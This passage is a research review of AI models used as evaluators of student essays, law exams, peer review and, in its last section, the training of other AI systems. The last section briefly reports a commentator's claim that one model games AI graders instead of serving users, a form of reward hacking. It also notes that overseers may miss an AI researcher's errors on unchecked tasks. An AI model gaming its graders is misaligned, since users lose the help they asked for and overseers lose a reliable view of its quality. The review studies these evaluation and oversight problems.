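The models mostly gave extra weight to features that human markers also seemed to reward, such as a rich vocabulary. Complex sentences were the apparent exception, as they were associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks. This is consistent with the higher scores ChatGPT gave to difficult REF abstracts. However, the estimate for human markers is imprecise, and they could have rewarded complex sentences nearly as much as the models did. The difference between AI and human marking also varied by university.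 At Nottingham, AI marks followed the features no more closely than human marks did.

Neither rescaling nor general criteria would change these style weights. A rubric specifying what to look for in a particular answer might change them, because less of the mark would depend on the prose.

### Rubrics written for the question

The psychology criteria were general. In the short version for Cambridge, a First requires "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis". That could apply to almost any essay, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as range or originality. A law examiner's marking scheme, by contrast, usually lists the issues in a particular case and the points each is worth.

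*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how 27 models graded two sets of answers by German law students. For the first set, 16 students had five hours to analyze a dispute over a city's ban on feeding pigeons. For the second, 71 students wrote much longer take-home answers to a criminal case. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between AI and human marks for two models from the same company.

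| Information in the prompt | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.576 | 0.309 | 0.596 | 0.181 |
| Instructions and rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.145 |
| Instructions and sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| All three | 0.911 | 0.599 | 0.361 | 0.086 |

GPT-5 improved greatly, and in public law it agreed with the instructor as closely as human assistants with the same rubric did. But the same information made GPT-5.1 worse in both subjects, so a university that had tested GPT-5 and then accepted a routine upgrade could have got a much worse marker. The 0.911 figure also calls for some caution because it comes from 16 answers. The instructor who marked them had written both the rubric and the solution, so the result mainly shows that GPT-5 could apply one person's scheme the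 way he did.

American results are similar. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, found that an AI's grades on law exams correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93 when it had a detailed rubric. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and AI systems mark legal answers, reports that correlations across the study's four exams ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 with the rubric and from 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task does more than anything else to align AI marks with human ones.

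Making a rubric longer doesn't have the same effect. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of instructing AI graders on four sets of work that experts had scored, including 235 school essays and 48 answers about specialist biology. One plain rubric in one prompt generally worked best. When a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, the error on school essays hardly changed, but GPT-4.1's error in scoring answers to harmful requests rose from 10 to 44 percent of the scale. A program that tuned the prompt automatically, using essays written by AI, increased GPT-4o's error on the school essays from 12 to 33 percent.

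Splitting the rubric up did help some weaker models. When a biology answer had to include several separate facts, asking about them one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26 to 16 percent. The same change made the stronger GPT-4.1 slightly worse, so the benefit may disappear with better models. All the models in the study were already old when it came out.

A rubric may help when it contains something the model couldn't have worked out, which could explain these mixed results. An examiner's scheme for the pigeon case includes how many points each issue is worth, which nobody could guess. General criteria mostly repeat what a model has seen many times in training, and when a model elaborates on a rubric, it adds only its own guesses.

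A scheme like this can correct ranking errors because it specifies which content deserves credit. It can also correct severity if it sets how points become grades. It will correct an imposed norm only if it covers the convention involved. A philosophy department could add that hedging a claim loses no marks, or that the thesis may come at the end, but the department would have to know that the evaluator was getting these things wrong. Mathew and colleagues gave their models the rubric for every essay, and the models still overrated short, underdeveloped ones.

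A detailed scheme can also impose a norm of its own. German courts protect what Nagl translates as a candidate's "answer latitude", which means an examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one. An evaluator that checks answers against a single sample solution could easily make this mistake. *BenGER*, a test based on German legal cases, gives some reason for concern. According to Nagl, its AI judge disagreed with human markers most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the sample solution. Overall, the judge agreed well with the human reviewers, and *BenGER* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between its scores and their average. The reviewers also disagreed a lot among themselves, with an average gap of 24 raw points between the highest and lowest score for the same answer.

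Nagl found no study that had deliberately given an AI marker correct but unexpected answers. Such a test would be useful outside law too, because it resembles a matched rewrite that changes the reasoning behind a conclusion without making it better or worse.

An evaluator with a rubric can also miss serious faults. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an AI judge had the criteria and the correct legal analysis for a public procurement exam. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The AI judge seems to have added up points for what was right, whereas the committee treated one grave mistake as decisive. In E-rater, long words and a long text likewise made up for bad grammar.

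It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the humanities. A legal case contains a fairly definite set of issues, even if lawyers disagree about them. Nobody could list the issues in "Was Hume right about miracles?" in the same way without deciding in advance what a good essay would say.

### An expert role

Telling a model that it is an expert in the field is much easier than writing a marking scheme. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested expert instructions of this kind with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and got two chatbot answers to each. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

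| Field | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4 in an expert role with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 64% | 72% |

Agreement rose by four percentage points in both fields when GPT-4 was prompted to act as an expert. With 25 questions, each question accounts for four points, so the role may have changed only one verdict in each field, which is too little to show that it helped.

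The experts also answered narrower questions, and the role seems to have made GPT-4's judgments of clarity worse. Its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70 percent to 40 percent, though these figures are probably based on about ten questions. The psychologists and dietitians considered an answer clear if it was short and simple, while GPT-4 tended to call an answer clear if it was detailed. One psychologist said that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive–compulsive disorder.

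This is good evidence that an evaluator can misread a contested word, because both sides gave their reasons. However, a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones. Calling the model a psychologist didn't tell it what psychologists mean by clarity. A rubric such as "a distressed client could follow this on first reading" would have come closer to doing that. GPT-4's other failures had less to do with norms. It overlooked dangerous advice, such as an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, and a definition of clarity would not have prevented that.

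Assigning the evaluator an expert role can at best correct a wrong guess about whose standards apply. If a model already recognizes a philosophy paper, being assigned the role of philosopher adds little. Every prompt in the three-university study included such a role, so it clearly wasn't enough to fix the problem, but we don't know whether it had any effect because there were no prompts without one for comparison.

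### Marked examples and training on local marks

Examples can convey standards that people find hard to put into words. A department could show the model a few marked essays, or train it on many. Corsi and colleagues did neither, because they wanted to test models as most staff would use them. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 came close to human agreement on short second-language essays only when it had seen marked examples.

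A few graded examples can show a model how harshly to mark and how much of the scale to use, so they could plausibly reduce severity error and bunching. They could also correct a style weight, but only if the department chose them for that purpose. If every top essay in the set opens with its thesis, the examples will reinforce that convention. Including a top essay that saves its thesis for the end, and a weak one that states it in the first line, would suggest to the model that the position doesn't matter. No study has tried this on AI markers from different fields. Results can also depend heavily on which examples a model sees and in what order, although the evidence for that comes from older models.

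Training the evaluator on local marks can in principle correct more than any other remedy, because it can adjust severity, ranking and style weights together. But the evaluator learns to copy whatever the local markers do, including their mistakes. If the department's staff underrate essays by second-language writers, a well-trained evaluator will too.

It also needs a lot of marked work. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe a study that trained models on about 17,000 American school essays. The best model reached a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for human markers. A university department rarely has that many marked essays. The psychology study had 761 pieces of writing from 87 different assignments, or about nine for each. Unusual essays would be even rarer, so a model might learn the department's typical standards well but still misjudge the few students who write differently.

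Training a model to be a good marker in general is no substitute. Dev and colleagues tested Prometheus, a family of models trained to evaluate text with a rubric. On school essays, its error was 29 percent of the scale, compared with 12 to 14 percent for general models with the same rubric. The researchers attributed this mainly to Prometheus being based on an older, weaker model.

### Panels of evaluators

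Averaging several markers works when their errors differ. For three equally accurate markers whose errors have a correlation of *r* with each other:

> typical error of the average = typical error of one marker × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and averaging cuts the typical error by 42 percent. In the psychology study, the correlations between the three models' errors were between 0.90 and 0.93, which would allow a reduction of only about 3 percent. Corsi and colleagues got roughly that reduction. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 9.6 points for a single model and 9.3 for the average of all three.

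The three models came from different companies, but all erred in the same direction on 63 percent of the work. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so on 19 percent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the staff, so a university that took agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have been misled there.

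Some of the shared error may come from the human marks. If a tired marker gave a good essay 55, three accurate models would all seem too generous. The models' errors still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers adjusted for the human mark, but that adjustment can't remove the marker's mistakes. With a second, independent human mark for each piece, the researchers could have measured how much of the shared error came from the models.

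Al Zubaer and colleagues had more success with panels in law. Three fairly small open models reached a kappa of 0.488 on the criminal case as a panel, while the best of them reached only 0.336 alone. This gain came from taking the lowest of the three marks, which suggests that the models' marks were too high. If so, the panel was mostly correcting a severity error, and subtracting a few points from one model's marks might have worked nearly as well. Taking the middle mark from three larger models also raised kappa on the pigeon case, from 0.790 to 0.881, but again on just 16 answers.

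A panel is least useful when all its members share a norm. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers to questions from the Thai bar exam. People and models agreed well where the marking rules were explicit. On questions where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, the examiners split between two defensible readings of the rules. 22 of the models gave marks that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. The minority was only one examiner, but adding more models of this kind would not have reproduced that examiner's reading.

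The study also points out a problem with choosing the evaluator that agrees best with a group of experts. This method favors a model that follows the majority, so a model that represented a smaller school of thought would not be chosen even if it were available.

In theory, a panel of evaluators could correct norm imposition if its members had learned different norms, for example if one had trained on philosophers' judgments and another on engineers'. The evaluator trained on philosophers' judgments should then decide on philosophy papers, rather than having its judgment averaged with the others', just as the political scientist on the funding panel kept quiet about history. Nobody in these studies has built such a panel.

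### Human review

A common proposal is to let AI mark most of the work and have people review the cases where the AI evaluators disagree. This can catch errors peculiar to one model, but it will miss errors that all the models share, which were the main problem in the psychology study.

A model's own confidence is no better as a guide to its accuracy. Corsi and colleagues asked for a confidence rating out of 100 with every mark. More than half of Claude's ratings were 62, and GPT-5.4's ratings were slightly higher when its errors were larger.

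It is much safer to compare the AI's mark with an independent human mark, as ETS did with e-rater on the GRE. This comparison can reveal any of the errors, including an imposed norm, if the human marker knows the field. It saves less because someone still has to read every essay, but the AI can replace a routine second marker.

Nagl explains that German law already requires examiners to read each script personally and evaluate it independently. EU law also restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, so an examiner who just adopted the AI's mark could be breaking the law. But examiners might not check the AI's marks carefully. Markers tend to drift toward a mark they have already seen, and Nagl found no test of whether examiners correct an AI's confident mistakes. Having examiners decide on a mark before seeing the AI's would avoid this drift.

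If a university can't afford to have staff read everything, they could mark a random sample from each subject and type of assignment without seeing the AI's marks. At Manchester Metropolitan, a sample of 100 research reports would have measured the models' average harshness to within about two points. The same sample would be much less likely to reveal an error that affected only a few unusual writers, such as students who had learned to save the thesis for the end. Those students would need a way to appeal to someone who will read the essay afresh.

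## What happens to writing when people revise to satisfy an AI evaluator?

A student who loses marks for saving the thesis for the end will find it easier to put the thesis first next time than to appeal. If enough students do that, teachers will have few good examples of essays that build up to a thesis, and the next class will learn from essays that open with one. An evaluator's skewed scores could therefore change how a whole community writes, including people who never use the evaluator.

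Researchers have observed parts of the first step. People adopt wording that an AI offers, and AI reviewers give higher scores to papers that an AI has polished. None of the studies below shows that other writers then copy the revised texts, or that a field has lost a norm because AI evaluators marked it down. Those later steps are inferences from how people normally learn to write.

### How fast a norm could weaken

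Take hedging in philosophy, which Hyland put at 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words. Suppose an evaluator gives its highest scores to papers with 8.5. Each year's authors start from the previous year's average, half of them check their drafts with the evaluator, and those who do move a tenth of the way toward what it prefers. Then:

> next year's rate = this year's rate − 0.5 × 0.1 × (this year's rate − 8.5)

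The rate falls by only half a hedge in the first year, but after ten years it is down to 14.5. If referees also made authors close 5 percent of the gap to the old norm each year, the rate would level off at 13.5. So a lot depends on whether referees keep to the old norm, and new referees will have learned what philosophy sounds like from recent papers, which hedge less.

Every number in the example except the first is invented. Even if philosophers hedged less in ten years, it would be hard to know whether AI was the cause. The fall in the example is 22 percent, and sociologists cut their hedging by 21 percent between 1965 and 2015 without AI's influence. To find out, researchers would have to compare authors who revised for an AI evaluator with similar authors who didn't.

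### Moving a paper between fields

Researchers have long revised their work to suit evaluators from other fields. For *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) surveyed 78 researchers. Of these, 66 had adapted a paper for a different research community, for example after a rejection. They nearly always changed the introduction. Ten of them then brought two or more versions of an introduction to an interview and explained what they had changed and why.

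The four kinds of norm described at the start come from the interviews. Structural norms cover length and the use of tables and figures. Stylistic norms cover jargon, readability, formality and wordiness. Rhetorical norms cover the kind of evidence readers in a field expect, the order of the argument, and which contribution the author presents as the main one. Citational norms cover which works an author has to cite and whether to quote them. Nine of the ten researchers said they reframed a paper's contribution when they moved the paper, and seven changed its length. One had learned that clinicians "like seeing numbers everywhere", while another said that introductions in some humanities publications are supposed to tell a story.

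Bhatt and colleagues then compared the introductions of 81,178 papers from 11 communities, all within computer science. Papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language technology, mentioned tables most often, and computer vision papers mentioned figures most often. Education papers had the most distinctive vocabulary. Formality hardly varied between communities, though the measure may have been too crude to pick up differences.

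Finally, five language models adapted introductions from one community for another, producing 550,000 rewrites. The vocabulary almost always moved toward the target community's. Nearly everything else moved in the same direction whatever the target was. Introductions got shorter and harder to read, and mentioned fewer tables and figures. Machine-learning introductions are longer than average, at 695 words compared with 602 in the other communities, yet one GPT model cut an average of 364 words from a random sample it was adapting for machine learning. (The paper counts the shortening as correct for NLP, where it describes introductions as shorter than elsewhere. Its own table has them longer, at 648 words compared with 531.)

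These models matched each community's vocabulary but followed few of its other norms, so a model that can recognize a field can't necessarily write for it. Bhatt and colleagues call the result homogenization. The term fits in one sense, because an introduction rewritten for education would come out much like the same one rewritten for machine learning. But shifting all papers in the same direction doesn't necessarily bring different fields' papers closer together. For example, cutting 200 words from every introduction would leave the differences in length unchanged.

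The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini, are also old now. The study tested how they rewrite, which may differ from how they score. A model does both when a writer asks it for criticism and then asks it to fix the problems.

### Suggested wording

Accepting an AI's suggested wording takes less effort than working out how to satisfy an AI evaluator. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for leave. Some participants wrote unaided, while the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

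With suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more alike. Their average similarity, calculated from numerical representations of the texts, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones to measure how far each group's writing had shifted. The Indian texts moved 0.22 standard deviations toward the American style, and the American texts moved 0.12 toward the Indian style.

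The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat every pair of texts as independent, even though the 2,784 unassisted pairs came from only 53 people. A test on the emails is more convincing. A program trained to identify an email writer's country was right for 82.9 percent of unassisted emails but only 60 percent of assisted ones, where guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55 percent.

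The suggestions reduced errors by about as much in both groups, so corrected grammar doesn't explain the change. The assisted writing also lost some content. Unaided descriptions of Diwali often included worship and other religious details, while the assisted ones focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

AI drafts can also pull writers toward norms that aren't American. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 175 Japanese and American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Each draft pulled the emails toward its own style, and the pull was stronger when that style was foreign to the writer. This difference is partly automatic, because a draft that already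 sounds like the writer can't change the email much. The researchers also picked drafts that contrasted as much as possible. Still, if people drift toward the style of whatever draft they are given, an AI that had learned a field's own norms could help preserve those norms.

Editing an AI draft only partly removes the AI's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their personal style, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts.

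### Advice that leaves the wording to the writer

An evaluator often gives only a score or comments, and there is some evidence that this kind of help changes writing less than heavier use of AI does. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who were allowed to use GPT-4o mini, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, and their essays were about as varied in meaning as those written without AI. The heavy users' essays were more alike in meaning. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so the light users may have had more to say in the first place.

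A second experiment in the same study avoids that problem because everyone worked from the same kind of feedback. Eighty-six university students had revised essays about self-driving cars in 2021 after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to three language models. The models made large changes that took the essays in a common direction, whereas the students had made small changes that took theirs in different directions. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

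The feedback was the same, so the uniformity must have come from the models' rewriting. If a philosopher gave a model a draft and a referee's comments, the model might remove half the *I*s even though the referee had never objected to them. Whether first-person pronouns are removed may depend on the model or the type of text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-associated abstracts scored higher than human ones on first-person pronouns.

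The same contrast appears in creative work. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that writers who received metaphors from an AI produced the most uniform set. Those who used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors produced a set about as varied as writers without AI did.

Newer experiments mostly test whether feedback improves writing. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 economics students. For some reviews, an AI suggested comments that teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore. Students who got this feedback wrote better revisions than those whose assistants had no AI help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), drafts improved by an average of 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale after AI feedback, with no clear difference between objective and flattering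 feedback.

These results are about quality, and essays can improve by a course's standards while becoming more alike, for instance if the AI tells every student to state the main claim sooner. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) notes that little is known about how models' biases show up in writing feedback.

The light users in the essay experiment also had nothing to gain by satisfying the AI. An author who knew that ChatGPT tended to give difficult abstracts higher scores, and whose promotion depended on such a score, would have a reason to make an abstract difficult. Experiments with optional advice probably understate how much people would change their writing to satisfy an AI evaluator.

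### AI reviewers

Peer review gives authors a reason to satisfy the evaluator, because a reviewer can keep a paper from being published. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. AI reviewers scored every paper from 1 to 10, and a paper needed an average of 6 for acceptance.

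The AI reviewers accepted 78 percent of the AI-written papers and 49 percent of the human ones. The AI authors had predicted their results instead of running experiments, which would have taken too long. Accepting made-up findings is a more basic failure than preferring the wrong style.

As a check, human annotators compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, chosen because the AI scores most strongly favored the AI-written paper. The annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7 percent of the time and the AI-written one 33.3 percent. Those percentages are consistent with 30 judgments, with 17 for the human-written paper, 10 for the AI-written one, and three ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The check therefore shows that the annotators didn't share the AI's strong preference, but not that they preferred the human-written papers.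 Choosing the most extreme pairs also exaggerated the disagreement.

An AI then revised the rejected papers to answer the AI reviews. The average score of 35 human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02, and that of 22 AI-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09. Some of this rise would have happened without revision, because papers that were unlucky the first time tend to do better when rescored. For the AI-written papers, luck could in principle explain the whole rise, since 6.09 is below the 6.21 that all the AI-written papers averaged in the first round. But the revisions did some good, since people who checked 174 faults that rewriting could fix found improvements in 81.

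The polishing experiment is more informative about style. An AI rephrased paragraphs of human papers while keeping their content, and scores rose with the share of the paper it had polished, from 5.69 to 5.94 at 40 percent. Human reviewers might also have scored clearer prose a little higher, so the 0.25 increase isn't necessarily all error, but an author could get it without improving the research.

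Li and colleagues also argue that AI reviewers undervalue critical work, such as papers about bias and risk. If they are right, authors would learn to criticize less. The AI reviewers still rejected about 5 percent of the human-written papers after five rounds of revision, and the low-scoring papers were disproportionately on critical topics. But ICLR's human reviewers had given the persistently rejected papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted just one of them, so the AI reviewers may not have undervalued these papers.

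The changes authors make also depend on what reviewers ask for, and AI and human reviews differ. A detection program classed 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared one such review with one human review for each of about 9,000 papers. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 versus 4.13). They commented on reproducibility 136 percent more often, while the human reviews criticized clarity 58 percent more often.

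Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, found a similar difference across 11,560 papers from the previous year's conference. About 45 percent of the weaknesses in human reviews concerned a paper's ideas, significance or awareness of its limitations, compared with 38 percent in reviews by Gemma 3 27B, which focused more on procedure. In a sample of 600 papers, a prompt that stressed the concerns of expert reviewers raised Gemma's figure to only about 41 percent. The prompt mainly made the criticisms more elaborately argued, and so less like those in the human reviews. Gemma also classified the weaknesses, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

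Authors who revised to satisfy such reviewers would probably add experiments and procedural detail, and spend less time framing the work. This is a guess, since both studies covered only reviews.

### Comparing research communities

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) collected the reviewing rules at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals. Of the journals, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI, compared with 13 of the conferences. The pressure to write for an AI reviewer may therefore reach medicine later if reviewers follow the rules, though ICLR's reviewers evidently didn't.

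The researchers then had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR and 31 to the journal *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 raised 52 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found in the ICLR papers, but only 33 percent for the journal. This might look like trouble with an unfamiliar community. However, the share of colleagues' points that a typical human reviewer raised fell as well, from 27 to 14 percent, so the journal's reviewers simply agreed less about what was wrong. (GPT-5's lead over the humans came mostly from writing much longer reviews.)

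The models also proposed an action for at least 97 percent of the weaknesses they identified, compared with 69 percent for human reviewers. Their proposals were more often for new experiments or analyses, while human reviewers more often asked for clarification or rewording. Requests for experiments would suit many machine learning papers but not work in history, where researchers can't run them.

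Fichtl and colleagues compared two kinds of venue more than two fields. They selected their 31 journal papers, all of which the journal went on to accept, by title words such as "transformer" and "language model". Because even these papers were about AI, the study can't show how a historian would fare.

Nearly all the evidence on AI reviewing in this section comes from ICLR, as does the experiment in which papers were rewritten to sound more or less assertive. ICLR is convenient to study because it publishes its reviews. Fichtl and colleagues cite one broader study, by Liang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with human reviewers' by 39 percent on ICLR papers and 31 percent on papers from *Nature* journals. If AI evaluators tend to impose the norms of machine learning, this would be especially hard to notice at ICLR, because researchers who submit there already follow those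 norms.

### The case for shared conventions

Variety in writing causes problems, mostly for outsiders. One researcher interviewed for *Research Borderlands* complained, "All these norms because they're not stated, you can only speculate". The same researcher had once upset reviewers by using the word "minorities" in a paper, which they took as a sign that the writer was an outsider. Another said that the way a paper is written can make it far more likely to be accepted, even with the same results. Human reviewers were maintaining these barriers long before AI. A tool that warned newcomers about such words, or moved their main point to where reviewers look for it, would help good work get a fair reading.

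Second-language writers may gain the most. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that AI adaptation could help people who aren't fluent in English get past structural barriers. In the experiment with suggestions, Indian participants finished their texts 35 percent faster, in about three minutes instead of four and a half. Help with language needn't make everyone sound alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, second-language writers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, even when AI refined their writing.

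This argument applies to some conventions more than others, depending on what they do. Readers benefit when papers put the thesis in the same place, and writers lose little by moving it. But a philosopher's hedge can be part of the claim. When it is, deleting it to satisfy an evaluator changes what the paper says without making it easier for a newcomer to read.

Switching norms also takes work, and only writers who don't already share the evaluator's norms have to do it. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans (25 percent compared with 19), but they had to modify suggestions in more of their texts, and each one sped up their writing less.

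The advantage to outsiders may not last, either. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) summarizes a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science*, of millions of preprints from 2018 to 2024. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Papers with statistical signs of AI assistance had more complex prose on average, but among these, greater complexity was associated with a lower chance of publication. Researchers may have used AI more heavily in weaker papers, so the prose itself may not have hurt their chances. Either way, a busy editor can no longer infer much about the research from polished, difficult writing. The summary warns that editors and reviewers may go by the author's reputation and university instead, which would put outsiders at a disadvantage again.

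## What would the error do when AI evaluators supervise other AI systems?

Training changes a model to fit the scores it gets, and there are far too many scores for people to read. The model can't contest a score the way a student can appeal a grade or a researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal.

Developers already use AI evaluators for much of the judging that people used to do. During training, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, or a language model checks them against a rubric, and high-scoring answers become more likely. AI evaluators also often mark answers to benchmarks that have no answer key, such as HealthBench, and choose between research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) needed proposals to test how well models judge AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each research question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by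 the same model, human researchers read three of them.

The worry is that developers will trust an evaluator that does well on code and mathematics to judge ethics, history or policy too, where few people check its judgments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, make a similar distinction within AI safety. They let AI agents work on failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist, because they can use a benchmark to test whether a fix works. On tasks without one, the people checking an AI researcher's work can miss its errors.

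### Why a style penalty is worse than noise

Suppose two pieces of work differ in quality by 0.5, and an AI evaluator's judgment of the difference has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the evaluator takes off points for the better piece's style. Then:

> probability that the better piece wins = Φ((quality difference − style penalty) / noise)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. The better piece wins 69 percent of the time with no style penalty and 31 percent of the time with a penalty of 1.

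Repeating the judgment reduces the noise but not the penalty. If the evaluator judged the pair 25 times with independent noise each time, averaging would cut the noise to 0.2. The better piece would then win 99 percent of the time without the penalty, but less than 1 percent of the time with it.

Training has an effect similar to averaging because it combines a very large number of the evaluator's choices. Random mistakes sometimes favor one style and sometimes the other, so they mostly cancel, and the model still learns to produce better work. A style penalty doesn't cancel because it favors the same style every time.

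The penalty can also be hard to notice. Suppose the penalized style is unrelated to quality, so the better piece has it in half of the pairs and the worse piece has it in the other half. The better piece wins 31 percent of the pairs where it has the style and 93 percent of the others, so the evaluator is 62 percent accurate overall. That is only seven points worse than an evaluator with no penalty, and a developer might attribute the difference to a hard task. But the piece without the style wins 81 percent of the time, so a model trained on these choices would learn to avoid the style more strongly than it would learn to improve quality.

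Choosing from a larger pool makes the effect stronger. Suppose research proposals' scores would otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator subtracts 1 from every proposal written in one of two styles. If it chose between two proposals, one in each style, the penalized one would win 24 percent of the time. If it chose from 80, with 40 in each style, the top-scoring proposal would be a penalized one only about 7 percent of the time.

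A benchmark might not reveal any of this if an AI evaluator also grades it. The three models that marked psychology coursework made very similar errors, so the benchmark's grader could easily share the training evaluator's bias against a style and give high marks to a model that had learned to avoid that style.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish that AI graders in training caused this behavior.

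### Judging safety research

TASTE tests AI evaluators on a task with no answer key. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart after the discussion and had reported strong confidence. The AI evaluator must pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

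The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would do so 77 percent of the time, based on comparing the preferences with scores from the two researchers who hadn't discussed the proposal with the first researcher. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and those scores matched the preference 83 percent of the time.

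The models' scores ranged from about 41 to 60 percent. If 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, the best would probably have scored about 60 percent and the worst about 40, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. However, its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent as it did more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation for Fable 5's result, but the other models showed little sign of being able to do the task at all.

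The comparison arguably favors the humans, because they talked to each other and the models didn't. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent among those who reported strong confidence, and it rose to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a two-point gap, where one proposal seemed clearly better. The models were scored on the same pairs, but the 17-point difference doesn't show that a researcher working alone would beat them by that much on ordinary proposals.

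Another objection is that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. The models generally wrote no more than a few thousand tokens before answering. The proposals were modeled on four-month projects, and anyone deciding whether to commit four months would want to think for longer. More time could close the gap or widen it.

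The researchers' discussions also show why it is hard to set an expert baseline for this kind of work. Misreading the proposal caused 17 percent of their disagreements, which discussion can resolve. But another 21 percent came from weighting or combining importance, tractability and novelty differently. An evaluator that learned the majority's weights would still misjudge proposals by the standards of researchers who cared more about novelty.

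TASTE shows that AI evaluators have weak judgment on a task that is hard to check, but it does not test whether they impose one field's writing norms on others. The same model wrote all the proposals, in the same format and for the same field, so there were no competing writing conventions to compare. As with WritingPreferenceBench, accuracy near 50 percent isn't evidence that the evaluators apply a wrong standard.

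One result does look like a misplaced standard, though not one about writing. The researchers and the models were given the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' written justifications suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions.

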